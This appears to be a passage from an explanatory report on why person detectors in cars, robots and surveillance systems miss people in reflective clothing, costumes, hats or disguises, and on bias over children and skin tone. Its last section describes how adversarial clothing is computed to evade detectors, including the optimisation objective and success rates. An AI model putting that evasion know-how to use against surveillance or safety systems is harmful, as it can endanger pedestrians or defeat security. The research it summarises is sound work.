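- All six braked for a child dummy in dark clothes.
- When the child dummy had reflective clothing and a school backpack, only the Mercedes responded as well as before.

Even the Mercedes had trouble with the workwear. It sometimes warned too late, or braked without fully preventing the collision.

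The vest and the workwear are both reflective, so reflective cloth alone doesn't explain the failures. A vest covers only the torso, while full workwear usually has reflective bands on the trousers too. ADAC suspects that reflectors close to the ground confuse the software. Similarly, in the IIHS tests, the Mazda slowed for a reflective jacket but not for strips on the limbs. The child dummy is harder to interpret because its backpack also changed its outline.

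ADAC also suspects the software that classifies road users more than the sensors. In its test, both cars with only a camera and cars with a camera and radar had problems, according to Auto.cz's *Reflexní oblečení má chodce chránit. Některé automobily kvůli němu ale nezabrzdí*, a Czech motoring report. Adding radar therefore did not reliably solve them. A car can measure an object ahead and still fail to classify it as a pedestrian. If ADAC is right, carmakers could improve cars already on the road with a software update.

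ADAC's method may partly explain why it found more failures than AAA. Fakti.bg's *ADAC* reports that the testers first found a speed at which each car could still avoid a dummy without reflective clothing, then used that speed for the other outfits. If a car has almost no time to spare at that speed, a slight delay is enough to cause a collision. AAA used the same speed for every car, which may have left the better ones more time. Because ADAC's speeds differed between cars, its results can't be used to rank the six cars.

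European law does not require cars to detect pedestrians in reflective clothing, and neither do the tests of Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars. Like Kidd, ADAC still advises people to wear it, because the benefit of being visible to drivers outweighs the risk that an automatic system will fail.

### Hats, backpacks and umbrellas

Reflective material matters mainly at night. The most useful evidence on daytime clothing comes from track tests by Canadian road-safety engineers, which Kidd and Spivey cite when they warn that clothing can distort the human shape a detector is built to recognise. The engineers ran more than 1,000 tests with 13 cars from model years 2019 to 2021. They dressed adult and child dummies for a Canadian winter and compared the results with those for the same dummies in standard clothes. They tested each outfit at a speed at which the car had avoided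 the dummy in standard clothes, or at a slightly lower speed if the collisions were severe.

These tests are also the closest substitute for the missing hat test from the previous section. Four cars approached an adult dummy in a hat and jacket. Two did as well as before or better, while the other two warned later and hit the dummy more often. The dummy always wore the hat with a jacket, so it is unclear which garment caused the difference.

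The effect was clearer when the engineers added larger accessories, a bag and an umbrella, to the hat and jacket. All five cars tested then hit the adult dummy more often than when it wore standard clothes. An umbrella a metre across is about twice as wide as the dummy's body, and it adds a broad curve where a detector would normally find the outline of a head and shoulders.

For the child dummy, the backpack made the most difference. When the dummy wore a hat, a blue jacket and a backpack, four of the five cars warned later than they had for the standard dummy. The fifth warned earlier but avoided the dummy in only one of six runs, perhaps because its software requires stronger evidence to brake than to warn.

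The colour of the clothes had no significant effect, but the background did. Against snow, four of five cars hit the adult dummy more often than against asphalt. Two cars detected a dummy on a scooter at least as well as one on foot. A scooter is an unusual object, but it leaves most of the standing figure unchanged. The engineers concluded that the person's shape and contrast with the background matter most, though they warned that they had tested few cars and made few runs with each outfit.

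### The Marines and the cardboard box

In the most famous disguise story, people were trying to avoid detection during a test of a military system. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds military research, was developing the system to detect people approaching a squad in a city. Phil Root, a DARPA official, described the test to Paul Scharre, who included it in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells the story.

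For six days, a squad of eight Marines walked around in front of the system to provide training data. On the seventh, the developers challenged them to touch the robot without being detected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him. The article does not explain how the other three did it.

The methods presented different problems for the detector. The box hid almost everything a camera could use to find a person. Even a human guard might miss the two Marines in a single photograph, though a guard watching the scene would notice the box moving and hear them laughing. The tree probably hid much of one Marine's body, and image tests by Gilroy and colleagues showed how much that can hinder detection. The somersaulting Marines hid nothing, but a rolling body is nearly as wide as it is tall and lacks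 the standing shape of shoulders above upright legs.

Eight out of eight is not a reliable miss rate, because the story rests on one official's recollection, which gives no date for the test and no details of the detector, its threshold or its scores. It also includes no comparison with a Marine who walked up to the robot undisguised on the seventh day, so the system might have missed the Marines even without their disguises. According to Task & Purpose, Scharre himself cautioned that the result did not represent the technology of 2023.

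The test was also narrow, because the Marines only had to avoid being classified as people to win. A delivery robot could still treat the moving box as an obstacle and steer around it.

### Halloween costumes

Every Halloween, self-driving cars encounter people whose costumes give them unusual outlines. The published accounts from Google and Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's self-driving project, describe how the companies prepared for this but don't include how often their cars detected people in costume.

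In 2015, Google had children stand around its parked cars in Mountain View, California, to give the sensors and software extra practice. *Google's Self-Driving Cars Are Learning How to Act Around Kids* (Korosec, 2015) quotes the company as saying that its cars drive more cautiously when the sensors detect children, "costumed or not". Google said the cars do this because children move unpredictably and parked cars easily hide them. A child standing beside a parked car is much easier to detect than one who runs into the road at night.

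In a 2019 Halloween post, Waymo wrote that it was using machine learning to teach its software to detect pedestrians in many forms, drawing on 10 million miles of driving on public roads. It said that when the software encounters something unfamiliar, such as a group of people in inflatable dinosaur costumes dancing on a corner, the car proceeds more cautiously.

This second measure could work even if the detector fails to classify the dinosaurs as people, because the car only has to detect something large and unfamiliar moving near the road. In 2019, Waymo also relied on trained human drivers, whom it expected to be especially alert that week, so a safe Halloween would not by itself have proved that the software detected every costume.

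The Canadian tests are an independent reason for caution about costumes. If an umbrella or a backpack can change whether a car stops, an inflatable dinosaur costume could too, because it replaces the outline of the whole body. A witch's hat and cape leave more of the usual figure visible. However, the tests used cars with driver assistance, and the results may not apply to Waymo's self-driving cars, which carry more sensors.

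### Outline, surface and movement

The cases differ in what they changed about the person. None involved a print computed to deceive a detector. A later section covers such prints.

| Change | Outline | Surface | Movement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning vest at night | Same | Reflective torso | Same | All six cars stopped |
| Reflective strips on black clothes at night | Same, but may look broken | Reflective bands | Same | Two of three cars never slowed |
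| Reflective workwear at night | Same, but may look broken | Reflective and often fluorescent | Same | One of four cars stopped responding in AAA's test; almost all of six failed in ADAC's |
| Hat, jacket, bag and umbrella | Much larger at the top | New colours | Same | All five cars hit the dummy more often |
| Cardboard box or fir tree | Hidden or replaced | Cardboard or branches | Partly hidden | The system detected none of the three Marines |
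| Somersaults | Constantly changing | Same | Rolling | The system detected neither Marine |
| Halloween costume | Often changed | Often changed | Sometimes changed | The companies gave no detection figures |

Changes to the surface had the least predictable effect. In the Canadian tests, colour made no significant difference, and reflective workwear caused no extra collisions in AAA's daytime runs. At night, reflective clothing helped some cars respond to the dummy but stopped others from responding. The position of the reflective material seems to matter more than the amount, although the Honda that failed to respond to a dummy in a reflective jacket is an exception.

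The umbrella had a more consistent effect, as might be expected with detectors that learn the shape of a body. Strips on dark clothes may work partly the same way. They don't change the wearer's outline, but at night the camera may record only the bright strips.

The evidence on movement is the weakest. The dummies in the track tests crossed the road in much the same way whatever they wore, and the somersaulting Marines changed their outlines and their movement at the same time, so neither case shows the effect of movement alone. A detector that processes one image at a time would respond only to the Marines' unusual shapes. Software that also tracks motion between images might flag the rolling as suspicious, or it might filter out the Marines because they did not move like people walking.

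If the woman in the apartment corridor wore a jacket with reflective strips, the strips would look like ordinary grey tape to a robot without its own lamp, because they would send the light from the ceiling lamps back towards the ceiling. A delivery robot working outdoors after dark, with a headlight mounted beside its camera, would record the same bright bands as the cars.

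## Why does a detector fail where a person would not?

A detector can miss a person for several reasons at once. The best-supported explanation is that detectors learn from examples that include few people who look unusual. There is much less evidence about the roles of surroundings and movement. People also make some of the same mistakes, especially with masked faces.

### Rare examples

Training reduces a detector's total error over all its examples, so a rare kind of person has little influence on the result. Suppose a training set contains 100 people, three of them in wide-brimmed hats. A change to the weights would lower the error by 0.01 for each of the 97 others and raise it by 0.20 for each hat wearer:

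change in total error = 3 × 0.20 − 97 × 0.01 = −0.37

The total falls, so the training program makes the change, and the detector gets worse at finding people in such hats. If the program counted each hat wearer three times, the total would rise by 0.83 and the program would not make the change.

The clearest evidence that training examples matter comes from tests that change only the training data. The older detector, for example, missed fewer pedestrians in the Caltech scenes after training on Caltech's own images. But these tests compare whole collections of images, so they don't show how training data affects the detection of one kind of person.

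Children are the best-measured case. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight detectors on street photographs of 19,524 adults and 591 children, all at least 50 pixels tall and mostly or fully visible. On average, the detectors missed 23.8 percent of the adults and 43.9 percent of the children. The table shows four of the eight detectors.

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed |
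|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.1% | 26.6% |
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% |
| ALFNet | 36.6% | 53.5% |
| PRNet | 44.7% | 61.3% |

Cascade R-CNN missed the smallest share of adults, but it missed children about five times as often.

Rarity may not be the main reason detectors miss children. Li and colleagues suggest that the cause is children's small size in the image, and found that children and undetected pedestrians both tended to have small boxes. A 1.1-metre child 20 metres away appears the same height as a 1.76-metre adult 32 metres away. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to compare children with adults who appear equally tall. They would also need to count the children in the training data, since the figure of 591 covers only the test photographs.

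The detectors missed both children and adults more often at night than by day. The average miss rate rose from 41.3 to 63.2 percent for children and from 18.8 to 37.7 percent for adults. The detectors missed men and women equally often by day, but at night they missed 36.6 percent of women and 33.2 percent of men. A general shortage of women in the training data would not easily explain a gap that appears only at night.

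### Skin tone

Three studies have compared how well detectors find people with lighter and darker skin. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) tested eight detectors on American street photographs. Li and colleagues used photographs from the same collection. Gustafson and colleagues tested one detector on a much more varied set. Their figures in the table compare the lightest and darkest of ten skin tones.

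| Study | Measure | Overlap required | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues | Average precision | 0.5 | 92.0% | 91.4% |
| Wilson and colleagues | Average precision | 0.75 | 67.1% | 55.9% |
| Gustafson and colleagues | People found | 0.5 | 98.4% | 96.5% |
| Gustafson and colleagues | People found | 0.75 | 85.0% | 80.4% |
| Li and colleagues | People found | 0.5 | 69.9% | 70.3% |

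The gap between people with lighter and darker skin is small or absent when a loosely fitting box counts as a detection, and larger when the box has to fit closely. Detectors therefore usually find people with darker skin, but mark their position less accurately. A loose box is still enough to make a robot stop, though it might include lidar points from the wall behind the person.

Wilson and colleagues also tested whether the training data caused the gap. Their training images contained 2,724 labelled people with lighter skin and 789 with darker skin, a ratio of about 3.5 to 1. When they trained a detector with triple weight on the people with darker skin, its average precision at the stricter overlap rose from 53.5 to 58.3 percent for that group. It also rose from 59.8 to 63.4 percent for people with lighter skin, so the gap shrank only from 6.3 to 5.1 points. Unequal weight in training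 therefore seems to explain only part of the gap. The test included only 100 people with darker skin, and the researchers calculated that a result for that group could be off by as much as 17 points.

These studies don't support the common claim that detectors have particular trouble with darker skin in poor light. Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite Wilson and colleagues for a gap of 2.8 points in low light, but that number matches the gap Wilson and colleagues found across all lighting conditions. At night, their detector did better on people with darker skin (53.2 percent against 41.7), although the night images included only 15 such people. Li and colleagues found no significant average difference by day or at night.

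Face detection shows a more consistent gap. According to *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (2022), every model tested was less accurate on darker skin. But the gaps between groups generally shrank in dim light.

### Surface or shape?

A detector may also weigh the evidence in an image differently from a person. The best-known experiment is by Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, and asked people and neural networks to choose among 16 categories. People saw each image for 0.3 seconds. The researchers then counted the answers that matched either the shape or the surface:

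shape share = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + surface answers)

The share was 95.9 percent for people and 22.1 percent for ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. Most people called the picture a cat, and the network usually called it an elephant.

The network's design did not force this result. Geirhos and colleagues retrained it on images that a program had repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that surfaces no longer indicated the category. Its shape share rose to 81 percent. Another version, trained on both ordinary and repainted images, raised the average precision of the object detector Faster R-CNN from 70.7 to 75.1 percent on a standard test.

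In the Canadian track tests, a bag and an umbrella led to more collisions, while the colour of the clothes made no significant difference. This suggests that detectors don't judge people mainly by surface. If they did, an unusual fabric should matter more than an unusual outline.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) question the original experiment in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They note that the borrowed surfaces also contained pieces of shape and covered the background as well as the object. The people in the experiment answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

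Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, add that networks can have the same shape share even when one recognises far more than the other. A network that recognises 8 percent of shapes and 2 percent of surfaces has a shape share of 80 percent, and so does one that recognises 80 percent of shapes and 20 percent of surfaces. On the researchers' own images, which show shape and surface separately, ResNet-50 relied on the two about equally.

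Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time instead of setting two against each other. In one test they cut each image into 36 squares and shuffled them, which destroys an object's parts and its outline. In another they smoothed away fine surface detail. Twenty people and a range of networks then named the objects. The table shows how much of their original accuracy the people and networks kept.

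| | Squares shuffled | Surface smoothed |
|---|---|---|
| People | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 62% | 87% |
| MobileNetV3 | 22% | 76% |
| CLIP | 76% | 95% |

The older networks depended most on small shapes, such as an ear or the curve of a handle. Better training reduced this dependence in ResNet-50 without changing its design. CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, came closest to people. MobileNetV3 suits a robot with little computing power because it has only 5.4 million adjustable weights, about a fifth as many as ResNet-50. However, it did worst with shuffled squares. Shuffling adds artificial edges between the squares, which may have hurt some networks more than others.

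If person detectors also depend on small shapes, a hat could matter because it replaces the curve of the head, and reflective strips because they break the line of an arm. These experiments did not test that directly. Their 16 categories include bears, bottles and bicycles but not people, and the task was to name the one object in each image rather than to search a street scene.

Training with language seems to shift networks towards shape. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, tested vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. On a multiple-choice test, the models chose the shape in 53 to 74 percent of their matching answers, well above ResNet-50 but still below people. Rewording the question moved one model's share between 49 and 72 percent. Newer models may differ.

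*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that networks trained with language guidance relied much less on surfaces than ordinary networks did. In other recent work, Kim and colleagues found that two families of large vision models, OpenCLIP and DINOv2, favoured shape, and that the models best at using both shape and surface were also the most accurate.

### The surroundings

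A detector may use the scene as well as the person, because people in street photographs usually stand upright on a pavement or a road. Even in the standard HOG window, a figure 96 pixels high and 40 wide covers at most 3,840 of the 8,192 pixels, so more than half of the window is background. The program gives weights to the edges there too. A neural network with attention can use the whole image.

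A detector that relies on the background could give a lower score to someone in an unlikely place, such as a resident on a stepladder changing a light bulb.

The images with borrowed surfaces offer indirect evidence. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) describes a version of the test that removes the borrowed surface from the background but leaves it on the object. This change raised the shape share of ordinary networks about as much as retraining them on repainted images did. The object was the same in both versions, so the background must have influenced the answers. But that background contained a misleading surface, not an unlikely scene, so the result doesn't show that a detector would miss the resident on the ladder.

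The Canadian cars hit the dummy more often when the background was snow than when it was asphalt. This could be another effect of surroundings, but contrast explains it equally well, because snow changes how clearly the body's edges stand out.

To test directly whether the setting affects a detector's score, one could paste the same cut-out figure into photographs of a street, a corridor and the top of a ladder, then compare the scores. The test should also include the figure pasted back into its original photograph, in case the pasted edges lower the score by themselves.

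### Several small changes

The detector draws a box around many of the people it misses, but the box's score is too low to be kept. Khoshkdahan and colleagues measured miss rates with a score threshold of 0.25 and with no threshold. The difference is the share of people whose boxes the threshold discarded.

| Detector | Missed at 0.25 | Missed with no threshold | Share of misses due to the threshold |
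|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.6% | 1.2% | 79% |
| ALFNet | 34.1% | 7.2% | 79% |
| MGAN | 41.9% | 15.1% | 64% |
| CSP | 25.1% | 12.6% | 50% |

The figures in the last column may be somewhat too high, because a detector without a threshold also reports low-confidence detections, and some of these land on a person by chance.

Several small changes can together push a score below the threshold. Suppose a detector gives the woman in the corridor a raw value of 2.2, which the formula from the earlier section converts into a score of 0.90, above the threshold of 0.6. Each change below lowers the raw value a little.

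| Change | Raw value | Score | Result at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 0.90 | Found |
| She puts on a hat | 1.7 | 0.85 | Found |
| She also turns sideways | 1.2 | 0.77 | Found |
| The light also dims | 0.6 | 0.65 | Found |
| She also picks up a large bag | 0.2 | 0.55 | Missed |

Removing any one of the four changes would bring her score back above 0.6, so the bag is not the sole cause, though it may seem to be. If she took off the hat and kept the bag, the raw value would be 0.7 and the score 0.67. Testing only one change at a time would make each one look harmless.

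The hat also lowers her score more when other changes have already lowered it. It takes off 0.05 on its own but 0.12 when the other three changes are present, because the formula is steepest near a score of 0.5. A garment that makes no difference in a bright showroom could therefore matter in a dim corridor. The effects of real changes may not add up so neatly, since a hat and a bag together can affect a network's response in ways that neither does alone.

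People looking down a corridor have no fixed cut-off of this kind. Someone unsure about a shape can keep watching it, move closer or call out. A robot can do something similar only if its software keeps low-scoring boxes and treats them as a reason to slow down or look again.

### One image at a time

A guard who saw a cardboard box cross a yard would suspect that someone was inside, because boxes don't move by themselves. A detector that processes each image separately can't detect the movement. If the box moves at half a metre per second and the camera takes ten images a second, the box shifts by five centimetres between images. Each image shows an ordinary box on the ground, and the movement is visible only when the images are compared.

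Many robots do make that comparison, but often after detection. Tracking software can measure the box's speed and still label it a generic obstacle. To flag a possible person inside, the robot would need a rule or learned knowledge about which objects move on their own.

The same limit could explain why some cars didn't brake for a figure with reflective strips on its joints, since a single image doesn't show the walking movement that drivers recognise.

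People also do better with still pictures, so movement can't be the whole explanation. In Burgert and colleagues' experiment, each image appeared for 0.2 seconds, followed by a patch of visual noise to limit further processing. People still kept far more of their accuracy than the older networks when the squares were shuffled.

### How well do people do?

Published miss rates can make people seem better at spotting pedestrians than they are, because the tests count a pedestrian as missed only if a human labeller found that person in the photograph. If the labellers overlook a man in a dark doorway, he doesn't count as a miss for them or for the detector. Drivers also fail to notice pedestrians at night.

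Masks make it harder for both people and software to recognise faces. The Swaddle's *Why People Are Not Getting Better at Recognizing Masked Faces* reports that in a 2020 study masks reduced adults' ability to recognise faces by 15 percent. Researchers later tested more than 2,000 people to see whether they had improved with practice during the pandemic. They also tested the same people twice, 12 months apart, and found no improvement.

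NIST's 2020 mask tests showed that software adapted much faster. The 15 percent for people can't be compared directly with the programs' error rates, because the tasks were different.

How well people recognise faces also seems to depend on what they have seen. The Swaddle describes research in which participants from Egypt recognised faces in headscarves better than participants from the UK did. This resembles the effect of training data, although the lack of improvement among adults suggests that the experience may have to come early in life to help.

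Trained specialists can recognise a face from a small part of it. Nautilus, a science magazine, describes a 2026 NIST study of 27 forensic face examiners. Each had to decide which of two similar faces matched a third, which was completely covered at first. They could uncover nine features one at a time, including the ears, forehead, nose and mouth, and a points system rewarded them for uncovering as few as possible. After uncovering one or two features, they were right 90 percent of the time.

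Guessing would have been right half the time, but a robot that compares a visitor with 200 residents has a much harder choice. The researchers also cautioned that the test did not reproduce real-world conditions. The examiners' main advantage was that they changed which features they uncovered to suit each face.

Ears and foreheads gave the examiners their most accurate results, while chins and necks helped least. A woollen hat pulled down over the ears would also cover the forehead, so it might hinder an examiner more than it hinders a program that aligns faces by the eyes and nose.

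## Can clothing be designed to hide its wearer from a detector?

Yes, particularly if the designers can study the detector first. In tests with real garments, detectors have missed the wearer in anywhere from about half to more than 90 percent of images. But the designers ran most of these tests themselves, and clothes that work well against one detector may have almost no effect on another.

Clothing designed to hide its wearer from a detector carries an adversarial pattern, a print or object computed to make the detector fail. It is meant to stop the detector from marking the wearer, whereas a shirt printed with faces gives the detector something extra to find. It also works on a detector that nobody has tampered with, unlike the red beanie in the CSIRO video.

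### How a computer finds the pattern

Computing an adversarial pattern is similar to training a detector, except that the program adjusts the pattern's colours instead of the detector's weights. It changes the colours a little at a time to lower the detector's score for "person".

A pattern that works in one photograph can fail in the next, because cloth wrinkles, people turn and the light changes. The program therefore simulates many folds, distances and lighting conditions and lowers the average score across all of them. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, state the objective in a form that simplifies to

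choose δ to minimise (1/M) Σᵢ E[f(xᵢ′)] + λ g(δ)

Here δ is the pattern, M is the number of video frames, and xᵢ′ is frame i with the pattern added to the person's shirt. The function f gives the highest score of any "person" box in the frame, and E is the average over the simulated conditions. The last term is a penalty for abrupt changes of colour, which keeps the pattern smooth, and λ sets the size of the penalty. In words:

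objective = average "person" score + penalty for abrupt colour changes

A low average does not guarantee that the detector misses the wearer throughout a video. In this invented example, the threshold is 0.6:

| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Average score | Frames missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern A | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 2 of 3 |
| Pattern B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 3 of 3 |

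One clothing pattern can have a lower average detection score than another, yet fail to hide its wearer in some frames while the other succeeds in all of them. In *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025) address this by giving extra weight to the frames with the highest scores.

### The printed T-shirt

The first adversarial patterns against person detectors were flat. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023), a survey, describes an early one, a printed sheet that hid the person carrying it from a YOLO detector. But when Xu and colleagues printed that type of pattern on a T-shirt, YOLOv2 missed the wearer in only 18 percent of frames.

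A T-shirt design presented at a conference in 2020 took into account how a shirt wrinkles as its wearer moves, and the detector YOLOv2 missed the wearer in 57 percent of frames. The figure was 64 percent indoors, 47 percent outdoors, and 59 percent with new people in new places. YOLOv2 dates from 2017, so it was already old when the study appeared. A T-shirt with a pattern made for another detector, Faster R-CNN, evaded it in 47 percent of frames.

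These results come from 24 test videos and a threshold of 0.7. A lower threshold would probably have reduced the success rates.

The T-shirt worked best when its wearer was within about four metres of the camera and turned no more than 20 degrees away from it. At 30 degrees, part of the pattern was out of view and the success rate fell sharply. Beyond seven metres, the camera could not record the pattern clearly. When the wearer sat down, the detector missed them in only 32 percent of frames.

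These limits matter for a robot that films people as they approach. If the woman in the apartment corridor wore this T-shirt, the gap between her and the delivery robot would shrink from eight metres to four in 2.5 seconds. A camera taking ten images a second would record her 25 times before she reached the pattern's best range.

### What 57 percent of frames means

If every frame were an independent trial, the chance that a detector would miss the wearer ten times in a row would be

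0.57¹⁰ ≈ 0.004, or about 0.4 percent

Video frames taken a tenth of a second apart are not independent, because they show nearly the same folds, angle, distance and light. Suppose a wearer faces the camera for 57 percent of a long video, and the pattern on their clothing always works from the front and never from behind. The detector then misses the wearer in 57 percent of frames, and the chance that it misses ten in a row is also close to 57 percent. If the frames were independent, a robot would almost always detect the wearer within a second.

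Zhou and colleagues tested an outfit with a patterned shirt, trousers and hat on YOLOv3, with a threshold of 0.3, using 48 recorded clips of about 180 frames each. On average, the detector missed the wearer in 86.2 percent of the frames. In 19 of the 48 clips (39.6 percent), it missed the wearer in every frame. If the result in each frame were independent of the others, that would happen in about one clip in 400 billion.

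In the other 29 clips, the detector found the wearer at least once, which would trigger an alarm that responds to a single detection. The Woven City robot keeps a running estimate of whether somebody is ahead, so it might need several detections.

The patterned hat made a large difference. Without it, the share of missed frames fell to 61.7 percent, and the detector missed the wearer in every frame of only six clips. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the head is a strong cue for detecting and locating people. Hiding the head had only a small effect in European street photographs, but their camera looked steeply down from a height of 2.5 to 3 metres, so the head and shoulders took up more of the visible figure. The hat also carried a computed pattern, so the result provides little evidence about ordinary hats.

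The steep view may also have inflated the success rate. In the researchers' simulations, four older designs all worked better as the camera looked down more steeply. The weakest design's success rate rose from 7.3 percent at 40 degrees to 52.5 percent at 70 degrees, which suggests that the detector has trouble with people seen from above, whatever they wear. The real clips were filmed at roughly 65 degrees, and Zhou and colleagues give no figure for the same people in ordinary clothes. The delivery robot's cameras are below head height, so it would see people from a very different angle.

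### Patterns that cover the whole body

A single printed patch can lose most of its effect when the wearer turns. *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with a pattern that can cover a whole garment, so that part of it faces the camera from any side. The researchers made T-shirts, skirts and dresses from cloth printed with the pattern.

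*AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, August 2026) presents a shirt and trousers that look like camouflage. The researchers first tested the design in simulation against ten detectors, including Faster R-CNN, two transformer detectors and several versions of YOLO up to the recent YOLO26. The test images showed a digital person in street scenes, in sun and rain, at dusk and at night. When the pattern targeted YOLOv5, that detector missed the person in 97.5 percent of the images, compared with 12.8 percent for random camouflage.

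The researchers then had the clothes made and filmed people wearing them indoors and outdoors. The success rate was above 90 percent at most viewing angles around the body. Ordinary camouflage had almost no effect in the same test, so a busy pattern in similar colours is not enough to hide a person from a detector.

The real-world result is hard to assess because the main text of the study does not name the detector used for it or give the number of images or wearers. The effect of distance comes from simulation only:

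| Distance | Random camouflage | AdvTiles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 metres | 16.8% missed | 95.9% missed | 79.1 points |
| 9 metres | 32.2% missed | 60.8% missed | 28.6 points |

At nine metres, the detector missed more people in random camouflage, while the computed pattern lost much of its advantage.

Other designers have made clothing to hide the wearer from detectors that use thermal cameras. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) compares such clothing with ordinary clothes and a random pattern, worn by the same volunteers in the same positions. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) describes clothes designed to work against colour and thermal cameras together. Five volunteers wore them at distances of 2 to 15 metres, and the researchers collected 5,220 pairs of images.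 The table shows how often the detectors missed the wearer.

| Detector and camera | Ordinary clothes | Random pattern | Computed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv9, thermal, indoors | 7.1% | 26.5% | 80.1% |
| YOLOv9, thermal, outdoors | 8.4% | 23.0% | 76.9% |
| YOLOv11, colour | 9.4% | 8.8% | 61.2% |
| YOLOv11, thermal | 11.6% | 9.7% | 64.4% |

Three other systems that combined both kinds of camera did no better, missing 74 to 79 percent of people in the computed pattern and 15 to 20 percent of those in ordinary clothes. Adding a thermal camera therefore does not by itself solve the problem. These two studies are also some of the strongest evidence that adversarial clothing works, because their comparisons with ordinary clothes show how many people the systems would have missed anyway.

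### Detectors the designers have not studied

The designers computed these patterns by running the target detector on their own computers and measuring how each small change affected its score. Someone who wants to avoid an unfamiliar robot usually can't do that, and has to hope that the pattern transfers, meaning that it also works on a detector the designers didn't use.

The 2019 T-shirt patterns transferred poorly. In simulation, a pattern made for YOLOv2 or Faster R-CNN worked on the other detector only 10 to 13 percent of the time. Newer patterns often do better, but the results vary enormously:

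- Zhou and colleagues designed their outfit using YOLOv3. In the real clips, YOLOv8 missed the wearer in 84.1 percent of frames and a transformer detector in 62.8 percent.
- In simulation, the AdvTiles pattern made for YOLOv8 succeeded against FCOS 97.2 percent of the time and against YOLO26 63.2 percent of the time.
- Patterns made for the three systems that combined colour and thermal images fooled YOLOv11 in at most 1 percent of simulated images. A pattern made for several systems at once succeeded against four unfamiliar ones 76 to 99 percent of the time.

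A wearer who doesn't know which detector a robot runs can't tell which of these results to expect.

Developers can also train a detector on images altered to mislead it, a method called adversarial training. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) made a shirt and trousers to fool an ordinary version of Faster R-CNN, which missed the wearers in 96.1 percent of images. An adversarially trained version missed them in 5.5 percent.

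The researchers then made a second outfit using the ordinary detector and two defended ones, including the one with adversarial training. That detector missed wearers of this outfit in 64.8 percent of images, and eight other defended detectors missed them even more often. The defence worked against clothes designed without knowledge of it, but much less well against clothes designed with it in mind.

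### How far to trust the tests

Most of the tests are small. Zhang and colleagues used two wearers, both between 178 and 188 centimetres tall, and their published percentages are consistent with a total of only 128 images. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle. With so few trials, a patch that works 86 percent of the time would still have about a 5 percent chance of succeeding in all 20.

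Simulations can also exaggerate success. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) reports that digital patches lowered YOLOv3's average confidence score from 0.96 to 0.55, but the score was 0.88 with printed versions. Those patches targeted objects rather than people. The T-shirt's success rate fell less, from 74 percent in simulation to 57 percent on real wearers.

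Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, built digital copies of real scenes to test fixed patches from many positions. Patches that worked from the view they were designed for often failed outside a narrow range of distances and angles. Yuan and Zhang also found that the common method of pasting a flat patch into a photograph can predict high success in close, slanting views where the real patch almost never works. They tested rigid patches, so a full-body garment might work over a wider range.

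Comparisons by other research groups suggest that results depend heavily on test conditions. An earlier camouflage design called AdvCaT succeeded 73.6 percent of the time in Wang and colleagues' simulation, but only 40.8 percent in Zhou and colleagues', which used different detectors and camera positions. Both groups were also promoting their own designs, so neither was impartial. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), a study of defences, found that printed patches lost much of their effect with distance. In 540 images of 30 types of patch, average precision rose from 60 to 85 percent as the distance increased to nine metres.

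Even if a garment fools a detector in a test, a robot may still notice the wearer. *VFACamou* (2026), which describes a garment designed to fool drone cameras, notes that a detector may still draw an accurate box around someone whose "person" score has fallen. It also counts the attack as successful if the detector labels the wearer as something other than a person. A delivery robot could still steer around the mislabelled wearer, and a printed pattern does not change the distances its lidar measures.

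### Glasses, caps and infrared lights

Some earlier designs targeted face recognition. Xu and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which a patterned glasses frame fooled a face recognition system. A baseball cap with infrared lights did the same to FaceNet in 2018.

These accessories leave the torso and legs unchanged, so there is little reason to expect them to defeat person detection. The experiments are also eight and ten years old, and accessories that worked then may not fool current programs.

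Infrared light can interfere with a camera more directly. PetaPixel's *This Hawaiian Shirt Tricks AI Surveillance Cameras Into Thinking You’re Not Human* mentions a "hacker hoodie" with LEDs sewn into it to dazzle security cameras. The hoodie doesn't need a pattern computed for a particular program, but it works only if the camera is sensitive to infrared light.

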